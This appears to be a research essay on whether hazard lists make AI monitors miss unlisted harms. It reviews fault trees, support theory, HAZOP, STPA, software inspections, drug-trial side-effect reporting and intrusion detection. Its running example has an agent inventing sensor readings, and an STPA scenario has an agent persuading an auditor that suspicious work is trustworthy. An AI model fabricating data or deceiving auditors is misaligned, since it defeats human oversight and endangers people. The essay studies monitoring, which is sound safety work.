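Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. A faulty ignition coil comes to mind when the diagram shows it, but not when it is covered only by "all other problems." Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) supported this explanation. They found the same bias among managers and reduced it by having them come up with more causes. The managers received no new information, so at least part of the original error came from not thinking of causes they already knew.

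In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to separate availability from two other possible explanations. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If the starting system is missing from the tree, a person might remember that a starter motor can barely turn but file that cause under "battery". The other is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so whatever remains must be minor. To isolate the role of availability, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and separately observed which causes people could generate.

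The three explanations call for different remedies in a hazard list. If the problem is availability, the people who approve the list need help thinking of more harms. Clearer definitions would address ambiguity. If people trust the list too much, they need to know how it was compiled and where its compilers did not look.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true and not B is then:

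P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that A is a broad description, such as "all other problems", and that A₁ and A₂ are the specific possibilities it covers. The theory assumes that:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the possibilities within a hypothesis, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can increase people's support for it, and judging each possibility separately can increase it further. This explains why people give a branch more weight when it is split in two and less when it is folded into a catch-all.

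The students' answers allow a rough estimate of how much weight was lost, assuming that each branch's share equals its support divided by the total and that the full-tree percentages are the supports. The three branches left in the first pruned tree have a combined support of 53.3. The students assigned them 85.7% of the failures and the catch-all 14.0%, which implies a support for the catch-all of 53.3 × 14.0 / 85.7, or about 8.7. Its support was 7.8 before pruning added causes with a support of 39.0 to it. By this measure, the students gave the catch-all almost no extra weight for the added causes. For the mechanics, the same calculation gives a rise from 6.0 to about 15.3.

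The calculation assumes that the remaining branches keep their relative sizes. They roughly did in the students' first pruned tree, but in the second, the starting system lost most of its lead over the ignition system. The simple version of the theory does not explain this change. Ambiguity might explain it, if people filed more of the missing causes under "ignition".

### Doctors and "none of the above"

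In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested support theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Doctors gave gastroenteritis a probability of 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

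These doctors did much better than the students with the pruned trees, perhaps because few doctors need a list to think of appendicitis as an explanation for this pain. Unlisted harms from a new AI system may be much harder to think of.

In another experiment, medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and headache, and were asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. 20% said they would when the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious possibilities, such as bleeding around the brain.

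The longer text may have worked as a hint, since a reader could take the named diseases as the ones worth checking. Redelmeier and colleagues considered a similar objection to their probability results, that asking about a possibility suggests it is likely. If so, people should overestimate whatever they are asked about. To test this, they asked some students for the probability that a heart attack patient would survive a hospital stay, and others for the probability that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome didn't inflate its estimate. This is a good reply for the probability judgements, but it doesn't rule out a hint in the CAT scan experiment.

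### Prompts that give the catch-all more weight

Warning people in general terms that a list may be incomplete does little. The instructions for the car trees said that the categories were probably incomplete, but the students still assigned far too little probability to the catch-all. Prompting people to consider specific possibilities works better. A team can have people generate more causes, as Dubé-Rioux and Russo did, and can also unpack broad categories and compare equally specific possibilities, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise. Heuer advises intelligence analysts to identify the important things they don't know, consider what the answers might be, and adjust their confidence accordingly. Guide-word methods of hazard analysis make this kind of prompting routine.

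For the lift company, this would mean asking the people who approve the five-entry list to write down ten other ways the agent could cause harm before they estimate how much the list covers. Somebody might think of made-up sensor readings. Even if nobody did, the exercise should make the group less confident that the list is nearly complete.

More detail doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced physicians to each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average probabilities added up to 164% instead of 100%, and every group's estimate was higher than the rates in the medical literature. A team that judges one vivid harm at a time could overestimate each one in the same way. Making the estimates for all categories add up to 100% limits this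 problem.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that listing unrepresentative examples of a category can lower the probability people assign to it, contrary to support theory. A catch-all such as "any other serious problem, such as damage to a printer driver" might therefore get less weight than one with no example.

These studies all measure how people judge probabilities or choose a test, not whether they detect problems. A mechanic who underestimates the share of "all other problems" may still find a broken starter motor when a car comes into the garage. The results also don't show whether a monitor will use a catch-all entry when it reads a transcript, or whether a company will report an incident under the open clause of a reporting law. The studies bear on monitoring indirectly, because they concern the people who decide whether a list is complete enough and how much to spend on looking beyond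 it.

Those people need an estimate of u, the fraction of harms that are unlisted, and the fault-tree results suggest their guess will be too low. Suppose again that a monitor's recall is 0.95 on listed harms and 0.10 on unlisted ones. Students with the first pruned tree assigned 14% to the catch-all. A team that guesses the same figure for u will expect an overall recall of about 0.83, but if the true figure is 46.8%, overall recall will be about 0.55. The students' tree had lost half its named branches, so the error may be smaller for a list with fewer gaps.

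## Checklists in hazard analysis and software inspection

Safety engineers have long used methods that prompt people to think of hazards they would otherwise overlook. Software engineers have run controlled experiments on whether telling reviewers to look for particular faults makes them miss others.

Some checklists confirm that known steps have been completed, and others help people look for hazards. Surgical teams use the first kind to confirm that they have checked the patient's identity and marked where to operate, and pilots use it before take-off. The whole procedure is known in advance, so the list can be complete, and the main danger is that somebody busy skips a step. People using a hazard checklist don't yet know what they will find, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Good results from checklists in operating theatres and cockpits are therefore weak evidence that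 a hazard list will help a monitor.

### Finding hazards in the lift reports

The lift company could look for hazards in its reporting system by making a checklist from past accidents. Its five-entry list might have started that way, with one entry for each incident. Such a list is quick to use, and every entry describes something that has happened. But it will not include made-up readings until somebody discovers a case of them.

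Chemical engineers developed a different method called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. Analysts take one part of a process at a time and choose a variable, such as flow, temperature or pressure. They combine it with each of a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination describes a possible deviation, such as "reverse flow", and the analysts ask what could cause it and what would happen next. "Reverse flow" might lead them to consider liquid running back into the wrong tank.

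For the lift company, the variable could be the flow of sensor readings into the report. "More" suggests duplicate readings, and "less" suggests missing days, which raises the question of what the agent would do about the gaps. "Reverse" suggests readings in the wrong order, which could make a worsening fault look like a recovery. "Other than" suggests figures that no sensor produced.

STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the ways people and machines control a system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages. Analysts first name the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For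 every command, called a control action, they ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four situations:

- nobody gives the command
- somebody gives it and it causes harm, for example because it is the wrong command
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

In the last stage, they work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

At the lift company, the loss could be an injury to a passenger, and the hazard could be a faulty lift that stays in service. One control action is the engineer's order to inspect a lift. If the engineer doesn't give that order when a lift needs it, the analysts ask why. The report may have shown normal readings because the agent filled a gap, which can happen without any part of the system breaking. Mylius considers it an advantage of STPA that it can find such causes, because methods that look for failed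 components can miss them.

HAZOP and STPA both lead quickly to the made-up readings in this example, but anyone who already knows the answer can easily steer the questions towards it. The example shows how the methods work but doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Listing questions instead of harms

The company's five entries are outcomes, while the guide words and the four STPA situations are questions whose answers are outcomes that may never have happened before. A few questions can generate many possibilities. Applying seven guide words to ten variables gives 70 combinations to consider, and checking the four STPA situations for each of 25 control actions gives 100 questions.

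Somebody has to work through all of these, and many yield nothing useful. Mylius expects AI companies to object that STPA is slow and bureaucratic. In reply, he cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and it doesn't show what the same engineers would have found with another method. Mylius also suggests that language models could do some of the work, because STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks.

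A list of questions can have gaps too. A HAZOP team examines only the variables it has thought to include, and an STPA team starts from a list of losses. Mylius, for example, applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak secret code. His analysis starts with six losses, all borne by the company: stolen intellectual property, lower productivity, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal violations and disrupted operations. Harm to anybody else counts only if it leads to one of these. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add other people's losses, such as damage to national security.

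He followed one of the six losses and one of the 18 hazards, and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish their research. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is trustworthy. These findings are useful because they show new ways a harm could get past the safeguards, but that harm was on the list from the start, so they don't identify an unlisted one.

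Mylius says the analysis identified several factors that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario would need to address, though that argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. He did not ask a second team to analyse the system without STPA, and he accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. The safety frameworks AI companies had published by then mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

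### An experiment with three ways of reading

Before writing a program, software engineers often have several people look for faults in its requirements specification, the document that states what the program must do. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested how much the instructions given to these readers matter, using 48 computer science graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

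Each team inspected two specifications, a 24-page description of a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page description of a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of which they had planted. Participants read each document alone for up to two hours and wrote down every fault they noticed, then met as a team to combine their findings.

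All the readers received a taxonomy of eight categories of fault, such as missing functionality and ambiguous information. The "ad hoc" readers had no other help. The checklist readers also had detailed questions from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Each scenario reader had a procedure for finding one of three classes of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions.

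The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found.

| Readers | Specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals | Water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams found 51% of the faults with scenarios and 35% with the other two methods combined. The professionals found 38% and 21%. The checklist was no better than ad hoc reading for the students and significantly worse for the professionals, although each professional figure in the table is an average of only two inspections.

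The checklist also consisted largely of questions, so a list of questions is not enough to improve detection. Porter and Votta argue that its questions were too general and came with no concrete method for answering them. A reader asked "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" must decide what counts as an interface, where to look and what would make a definition unclear. An analyst asked a HAZOP question such as "what if there are fewer readings than expected?" at least knows which part of the system and what kind of change to consider.

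The study's design leaves some doubt about the size of the advantage. Teams that used scenarios for their first document also had to use them for the second, because the researchers worried that the scenario procedures would affect how those teams used the other methods. As a result, the researchers could not rule out that the teams using only scenarios were more able to begin with.

The team meetings did not help. Among the professionals, they added 5.0% of the faults on average but lost 6.7% that somebody had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some readers out of real faults, or that readers forgot them. An organisation that reviews a monitor's flags in several rounds could lose flags for real harms in the same way.

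### Faults outside the scenarios

The researchers estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, report that the scenario readers in the 1995 experiment found significantly more of the faults their procedures targeted, while detection rates for the other faults were similar under all three methods. The narrower assignment therefore does not seem to have made the scenario readers overlook the other faults.

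Suppose the scenarios covered half of all faults, and student teams found the uncovered half at the usual rate of 35%. To reach 51% overall, they would have had to find about 67% of the covered half (0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 35% = 51%). This calculation is rough, because only the overall figures come from the experiment and the finding about uncovered faults concerns individual readers, not teams. Still, the pattern is a clear gain on the targeted faults with no visible loss on the rest.

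This is good evidence that specific instructions don't always blind people to other problems, but it seems to conflict with the finding that radiologists missed a breast mass while marking lung nodules. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Unlike the radiologists, the scenario readers knew that their team's job was to find faults in general, and they had the full taxonomy in front of them. Their procedures also made them work through the specification closely, which gave them a chance to notice other faults.

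The taxonomy also limits what the result can show about unlisted harms. Other readers were supposed to look for the faults outside a given reader's scenario, but those faults still belonged to the eight categories that every reader had received. No group read without a taxonomy, so the experiment can't show how the list itself affected detection. The rates were "similar", but an experiment of this size could have missed a modest drop.

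*First Come First Served* (2022) reports a code review experiment that also found no narrowing. Researchers showed reviewers a comment that identified one bug, expecting them to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others, but the comment did not have this effect.

### Mixed results from the replications

Other researchers could not always reproduce the advantage of scenarios. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used the original materials with new participants at the University of Bari and found no evidence that scenarios improved detection (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*). Regnell and colleagues add that the 30 students did not even find significantly more of the faults that their scenarios targeted. Students again found other faults at similar rates with each method. This agrees with the 1995 result but adds little support to it, because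 scenarios that fail to focus readers on the targeted faults are unlikely to distract them from other faults.

Regnell and colleagues summarise two more experiments with the same documents. At Strathclyde, 50 students did better with scenarios than with a checklist on the cruise control specification, but not on the water level one. At Linköping, a study of 24 students showed no advantage for scenarios. The Linköping researchers also added faults to the list of known ones. The original totals of 42 and 26 were therefore probably too low, and the detection rates above are shares of only the faults that the researchers had found.

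A 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes, described by Regnell and colleagues, found that effect sizes varied too much across five of these experiments to treat them as repeated measurements of the same effect. The 1995 experiment and its Lucent replication gave the most similar results. Their participants were more familiar with the notation in the specifications and lived in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. The data can't show whether either difference mattered. If one did, fault-finding procedures work best for people who already understand the system, and a safety team couldn't expect good questions to make up for knowing little about what its agents do.

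Researchers have also tried giving each reader a point of view instead of a class of fault. One person reads as a future user of the software, another as its designer and another as a tester. Several experiments found that this worked better than ad hoc reading, at least for some readers and documents. Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption behind it, that people with different points of view find different faults. They gave each of 30 students one of the three roles. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, how quickly, or which ones.

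That result suggests that adding reviewers with different roles may do little to catch the problems a monitor misses, because the reviewers may all notice the same things. Shin's second model did catch what the first had left out, but it was told to look for omissions, which is a much larger change than reading as a tester instead of a user.

### Focus without a longer list

Unlike an ordinary checklist, a scenario gives each reader a narrower job and guides the reader through it step by step. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) tested the guidance separately by having 43 graduate students use either scenarios or checklists focused on the same points of view. The study found no evidence that the guidance affected how many defects the students found or how efficiently they found them, and the students were more willing to accept the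 checklists. Where scenarios do help, the narrower job may therefore matter more than the step-by-step guidance, though this is an inference because the study did not include a general checklist.

*Less is More* (2022) found that developers became better at finding vulnerabilities when they were told to focus on security while reviewing code. Adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code. A few developers said they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had not considered it at all.

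This explanation would not carry over directly to an AI monitor, which at least receives its whole prompt before it gives a verdict. Checklists may also still help people. *Less is More* cites earlier studies in which reviewers found more problems with a checklist than without one. Its own finding is about what a list adds once people already know which kind of danger they are looking for.

### Taxonomies in AI code review

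An AI model can work through a whole list however long and tedious it is, so a broad taxonomy might widen its search more than a person's. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 a checklist based on a taxonomy of 13 kinds of defect, from logic errors and missing checks to poor names and documentation. The model reviewed 1,438 changes to Go programs. Human reviewers had already commented on each change, and developers had then revised the code.

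The researchers gave the model's comments to a second AI model, which used them to revise the code. They counted a success if at least one comment led to exactly the same revision as the human one. By this strict measure, even the human reviewers' comments succeeded only 36.09% of the time.

Asking for every issue instead of the most important one raised the success rate from 17.15% to 21.83% when both prompts included the taxonomy. The average number of comments rose from 1.0 to 3.1, so part of the gain may come from having more chances to match. But some examples show the model leaving out a problem it could detect. In one, a programmer had given a constant a name that broke Go's conventions. The model suggested adding a comment to explain the constant when it had to choose one issue, but listed the naming problem second when it could include them all. A monitor limited to reporting the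 most serious harm in a transcript could omit others in this way, whether or not they are on its hazard list.

Sun and colleagues removed the taxonomy and the review guidelines together to see how the detailed prompt affected the results. They tried this with different amounts of surrounding code, four of which appear here.

| Extra code shown to the model | Comments, detailed prompt | Comments, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Success, simple prompt |
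|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.6 | 21.83% | 22.41% |
| Surrounding function | 3.7 | 3.0 | 23.62% | 23.90% |
| Similar code from related files | 3.9 | 3.0 | 23.99% | 22.14% |
| Surrounding function and similar code | 4.1 | 3.4 | 25.59% | 24.39% |

The detailed prompt produced more comments in all eight settings but more successes in only six. It did slightly worse in the other two, where the model saw no extra code or only the surrounding function. Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed guidance is more useful when the model has more material to examine. However, the differences are small, and the researchers removed the taxonomy and the guidelines together, so the effect of each is unknown.

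The measure also can't show whether the taxonomy made the model overlook unlisted problems, because a correct comment about a fault that the human reviewer did not raise receives no credit, whatever its category. And the taxonomy leaves out much less than a monitor's list of five specific harms would, since it has entries as broad as "functional defect" and few coding faults would fall outside it.

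The material a reviewer reads can matter as much as the checklist. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had AI agents audit the instruction files of a seven-part automation system, using a checklist of seven kinds of inconsistency. Over nine rounds, they found 51 defects (15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0). The agents read one file at a time in the early rounds, and later read files together when one part of the system depended on another. Fourteen of the defects involved more than one file, and an auditor that sees only one file cannot tell that it contradicts another.

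Calboreanu did not run a comparison in which the agents read everything together from the start, and he corrected the files between rounds, which may have introduced new defects. Readers therefore can't use the counts to separate the benefit of wider reading from that of looking again. He stopped after the agents found nothing in the ninth round, but they were still working from the same seven items and could have missed a kind of fault that none of the items covered.

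## Asking patients about side effects

Drug trials provide stronger evidence for lists than the software experiments do. Trial staff depend heavily on what patients tell them, because no blood test can detect a headache or a low mood. Staff can ask an open question, such as "how have you been feeling?", or go through a checklist of symptoms. They record any unwelcome medical change as an adverse event, whether or not the drug caused it.

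*Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking patients about side effects. In nearly all the studies that compared an open question with a checklist, patients reported more adverse events with the checklist.

### A trial with three questions

One of these studies, by Bent, Padula and Avins (2006), involved 214 men with enlarged prostates who had joined a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy. They all took a placebo for a month without knowing it, then filled in one of three forms, assigned at random. The first asked, "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" The second asked whether a medical problem had made them limit their usual activities for more than a day. The third listed 53 symptoms, grouped by part of the body, and asked which they had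 experienced.

The men given the checklist reported 238 events (3.2 per man), compared with 11 and 14 (0.16 and 0.20 per man) for the men asked the open questions.

None of these events could be a side effect of saw palmetto, because the men were taking a placebo. The trial therefore shows that a checklist gets people to report symptoms they would otherwise leave out, but it doesn't show that a checklist uncovers harm from a drug. Allen and colleagues list no result from the trial on whether the extra events were more or less severe.

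The wording of the open questions also exaggerates the checklist's advantage. A man with a mild headache could truthfully answer no to both and still tick the headache on a list. Two other studies in the review used blank forms instead. Ciccolunghi and Chaudri (1975) gave employees of a research company a form with three lines, a form with ten lines or a checklist. Spilker and Kessler (1987) asked pharmacy staff and students about symptoms in the past 72 hours, using either blank spaces or a checklist.

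| Study | Format | People | Events reported | People reporting any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent | "Significant medical problem" | 70 | 11 | 14% |
| Bent | Problem that limited activities | 70 | 14 | 13% |
| Bent | Checklist of 53 symptoms | 74 | 238 | 77% |
| Ciccolunghi | Blank form, 3 lines | 144 | 88 | 41% |
| Ciccolunghi | Blank form, 10 lines | 129 | 67 | 36% |
| Ciccolunghi | Checklist of 38 symptoms | 143 | 720 | 89% |
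| Spilker | Blank form | 132 | 229 | 80% |
| Spilker | Checklist of 25 symptoms | 166 | 581 | 93% |

Spilker and Kessler's checklist produced only twice as many reported symptoms per person as their blank form, compared with 16 to 20 times as many in the prostate trial. A low threshold for reporting and a short period to remember probably raised the blank form's count, though the studies also differed in other ways. People given ten lines reported no more symptoms than people given three, so a larger free-text box alone is unlikely to make people report more.

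In the studies that asked different people different questions, the share reporting at least one event was 12 to 64 percentage points lower with an open question. Allen and colleagues call these figures risk ratios, but their tables show they are differences between percentages.

### How serious the extra reports are

If patients mention their worst problems without prompting, the extra reports from a checklist may not matter much. There is some evidence that they do. Of the ten studies that used both an open question and a checklist with the same patients and looked at severity, six found that the open question brought out the more severe or bothersome events. In one of these, which included 92 people with high blood pressure, only 18% of the most bothersome symptoms first came up with the checklist.

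Rabkin and colleagues (1992) also found that the events psychiatric patients reported in answer to general questions were more distressing on average than those they reported on a checklist. But the checklist produced about five times as many reports, so it still accounted for 61% of the events rated severe or very severe, even though a smaller share of its reports were severe.

Asking about a named danger may also give staff more time to act before it becomes serious. In a study of 334 adolescents with depression, staff relied on spontaneous reports of self-harm for some patients and used a suicide rating scale every week for the rest. They recorded suicidal events in 8.8% of the first group and 20.9% of the second. The share with events classed as serious was similar (7.3% and 8.4%), but the median time to an event was five weeks without the scale and two weeks with it. The groups joined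 the trial at different times, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

The contents of the list also matter. Greenhill and colleagues (2004) asked the parents of 59 children on psychiatric drugs three general questions, then 18 questions about known side effects, then 24 questions that covered the body system by system. Parents reported 48 events in response to the general questions, 16 more when asked about known side effects, and another 129 during the body review. The body review also accounted for 19 of the 37 events that the clinicians considered clinically relevant, though 74% of the clinicians said it took too long. A hazard list made from past incidents resembles the 18 questions about known side effects, while the guide words of a HAZOP study are closer to the body review.

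### Why patients leave things out

*How experiences become data* (2013) describes how Allen and other researchers investigated why participants' answers changed with the way they were asked, in two trials of malaria and HIV drugs in South Africa and Tanzania. The researchers asked an open question, then used a checklist, and then interviewed some of the participants whose answers had differed. Participants had forgotten some problems and judged others insignificant or irrelevant, and some feared what would happen if they spoke up. Patients in Tanzania sometimes left it to the clinicians to decide what was worth mentioning. The checklist there raised the number of reported events from 23 to 43. All the additional events were mild, and staff thought the drugs were unlikely to have caused them. However, the researchers warn that staff who judge one patient at a time can miss a drug effect that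 becomes visible when many patients' reports are combined.

A checklist helps patients remember symptoms and shows them that a symptom is worth reporting, but it does less to overcome embarrassment. When Monteiro and colleagues (1987) interviewed patients taking the antidepressant clomipramine, 36% of those with sexual problems from the drug had not reported them on an earlier questionnaire that asked about sexual function. Some were secretly taking a lower dose to avoid the problem.

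Asking an open question more often can also catch side effects that patients would otherwise forget. De Vries and colleagues (2014) had diabetes patients keep a daily diary with an open question about symptoms for three months. A checklist for the same period picked up only 41% of the specific drug-related events in the diary. It also produced many reports that were not in the diary, so each method may have missed events that the other caught.

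An open question can be narrower than intended. Rabkin and colleagues asked patients general questions about "physical or health problems", and patients rarely mentioned problems with mood or thinking. The researchers suspected that the wording had made such problems seem off topic.

### Symptoms missing from the checklist

Huskisson and Wojtulewski (1974) came close to testing how a checklist affects the reporting of unlisted harms. They asked 30 people with rheumatoid arthritis whether they had noticed new symptoms that might be related to their treatment. They asked another 30 the same question and also gave them a checklist of 21 possible side effects. They then scored each kind of symptom by how common and how severe it was. The checklist group had higher scores for listed symptoms but lower scores for unlisted ones. Its total score was still higher, at 540 compared with 409 for the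 group asked only the open question.

If this result is right, a list can improve detection overall while making people less likely to report unlisted harms. The evidence is weak, because the groups attended different centres, where different staff questioned them, and Allen and colleagues could not tell whether the checklist group had also received the open question. If it had, the list seems to have discouraged people from mentioning anything else, but if not, they may have had no place to report other symptoms.

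A study of psychiatric patients by Jacobson and colleagues (1987) supports the same conclusion. In reply to general questions, patients reported about 1.6 times as many events when those questions made up the whole interview as when a checklist followed. Patients may have been saving their answers for the checklist, or interviewers may have been hurrying to reach it.

### Reports that have nothing to do with the drug

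People who read a list of symptoms may notice ordinary aches or talk themselves into having a symptom. In 1970, Barrowman and colleagues gave 24 medical students pentagastrin, which stimulates stomach acid, or salt water. With open questions, the students reported an average of 2.1 symptoms after the drug and none after salt water. With direct questions, they reported an average of 3.2 after the drug and 1 after salt water. The drug appeared to cause about two symptoms with either type of question, and direct questions added about one more after either substance.

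Trial staff can measure such background reports, and Bulpitt and Haslock suggested ways to do so in separate letters to the *British Medical Journal* (1974). Bulpitt compared written questionnaires from patients taking the blood pressure drug methyldopa with those from people not taking it. He found that 56% of the patients complained of sleepiness, but so did 31% of the general population. Haslock agreed with Huskisson and Wojtulewski that checklists bias both patients and observers, so he used a checklist before treatment to record existing symptoms and asked an open question afterwards.

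It is still unclear whether a checklist or an open question is better at showing that one treatment causes more harm than another. Some trials in Allen and colleagues' review found a significant difference only with the checklist, and others only with the open question. The reviewers also could not say how many of the extra reports were due to suggestion, because no study had an independent record of what patients had experienced.

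### Combining lists with open reports

Allen and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers, found that 12 of 39 intervention studies combined general and structured questions, while 10 used only structured questions and 7 only general ones. Companies also name "adverse events of special interest", such as liver damage, which trial staff must look for and follow up closely. Other events go into the general record. Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, distinguish harms that researchers specify in advance from those that emerge during a trial. They found that researchers rarely use statistical methods designed for either kind and mostly rely on simple tables.

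Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report any suspected reaction to a regulator. This is called spontaneous reporting. Staff code the reports using a large medical dictionary, and software then searches for pairs of drugs and symptoms that appear together unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the symptom, and b is the number that don't. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose 10 of 500 reports about a new drug mention tendon pain (2%), compared with 200 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (0.2%). The ratio is 10, so safety staff would investigate even if nobody had put tendon pain on a list.

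A high ratio justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the drug caused the symptom. With thousands of drugs and symptoms, some pairs will have high ratios by chance. Heavy reporting of one problem can also hide another. If publicity about a rash added 4,500 reports to the 500 in the example, tendon pain would fall to 0.2% of the drug's reports and the ratio to 1, even though the number of people with tendon pain hadn't changed.

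Spontaneous reports also can't show how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. *A study of automated information processing systems in drug reaction surveillance* describes a remedy that the statistician D. J. Finney proposed in 1964. A panel of doctors or hospitals would report every use of certain drugs and every event on a long prepared list. This would give both the number of people treated and the number harmed.

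### Heart attacks and the contraceptive pill

Open reports were the first sign that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks. Doctors described the suspected link in the *Lancet* in 1963, a year before Britain's reporting system for drug reactions began. Another study verified the link seven years later, but it was not generally accepted until 13 years after the first report (Venning, 1982, *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*). Heart attacks are common enough that a few cases among women on the pill could be coincidence, so researchers had to compare rates in larger groups.

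Venning reviewed every first alert to a suspected drug reaction he could find in four medical journals from 1963. Only 5 of the 52 alerts came from deliberate studies of a reaction researchers already had reason to suspect. The other 47 were essentially anecdotal. Twenty-eight were convincing at the time, and later evidence confirmed another 7. The remaining 12 were still unverified 18 years later.

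This is a good record for an open channel, but journal editors had already chosen which reports to print, and the reports sent to regulators probably include more false alarms. Venning's method also could not count reactions that no doctor noticed. He recommends that regulators sort reports by the strength of their evidence, for example by whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

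### Patients as witnesses

A list of side effects helps patients remember what they experienced. An AI monitor can read the transcript, so this benefit may not fully carry over. A list also shows that a problem is worth reporting, and that benefit probably does carry over. Without a list, a monitor may dismiss made-up sensor readings as irrelevant, much as a patient may dismiss a rash.

Patients also notice pain even when nobody has listed it, but a monitor isn't hurt by anything in the transcript it reads. Open questions may therefore work less well for monitors than for patients.

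Witnesses can know things that are missing from the record. *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (Weissman, Schneider and Weingart, 2008) studied this in Massachusetts. The main result, according to *Surveying Patients Can Help Reduce Occurrences Of Adverse Events In Hospitals*, was that nearly 23% of patients reported a complication during or just after their hospital stay, while reviewers of medical records found one in about 11%. The lift company's closest equivalent would be to ask its engineers and passengers about problems, first with an open question and then with a list. An engineer who finds a worn brake in a lift that was reported as normal has evidence that isn't in the transcript.

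The order of the questions matters less for an AI monitor, because the company can put the open question and the list to separate copies of the model so that neither affects the other's answer. The company could also sort the free-text flags into categories and compare them across agents, as drug regulators do with symptoms. If 2% of the flags for one agent mentioned gaps in data, compared with 0.2% for the others, someone could investigate before "invented readings" was on the list. This comparison only works if monitors or people have reported the problem at least a few times.

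## Anomaly detectors trained on known anomalies

Some monitors learn what to flag from examples instead of a written list. They can be trained on known bad cases, so that they flag anything similar, or only on normal cases, so that they flag anything different. Examples of bad cases work much like a hazard list, because they define the harms that the monitor learns to recognise.

If the lift company trained a program on transcripts in which agents had leaked data or deleted files, the program might not flag made-up sensor readings. A program trained on ordinary transcripts might flag a run of nine identical readings, but it might also flag a public holiday on which hardly anybody used the lifts.

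### Signatures and anomalies in computer security

Computer security faced this choice decades ago. Intrusion detection systems search the records of a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Some compare activity with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Others use anomaly detection, which models normal activity and flags departures from it. James P. Anderson proposed this in 1980 to catch people using someone else's account, who might log in at odd hours or read unusual amounts of data.

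A signature system can't match an attack that nobody has recorded. Anomaly detection might catch it, but Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how few false alarms a detector can afford. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which affects ten records. The probability that a record belongs to an intrusion, P(I), is then 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. The share of alarms that are real is:

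P(intrusion given an alarm) = P(I) × recall / [P(I) × recall + (1 − P(I)) × false-alarm rate]

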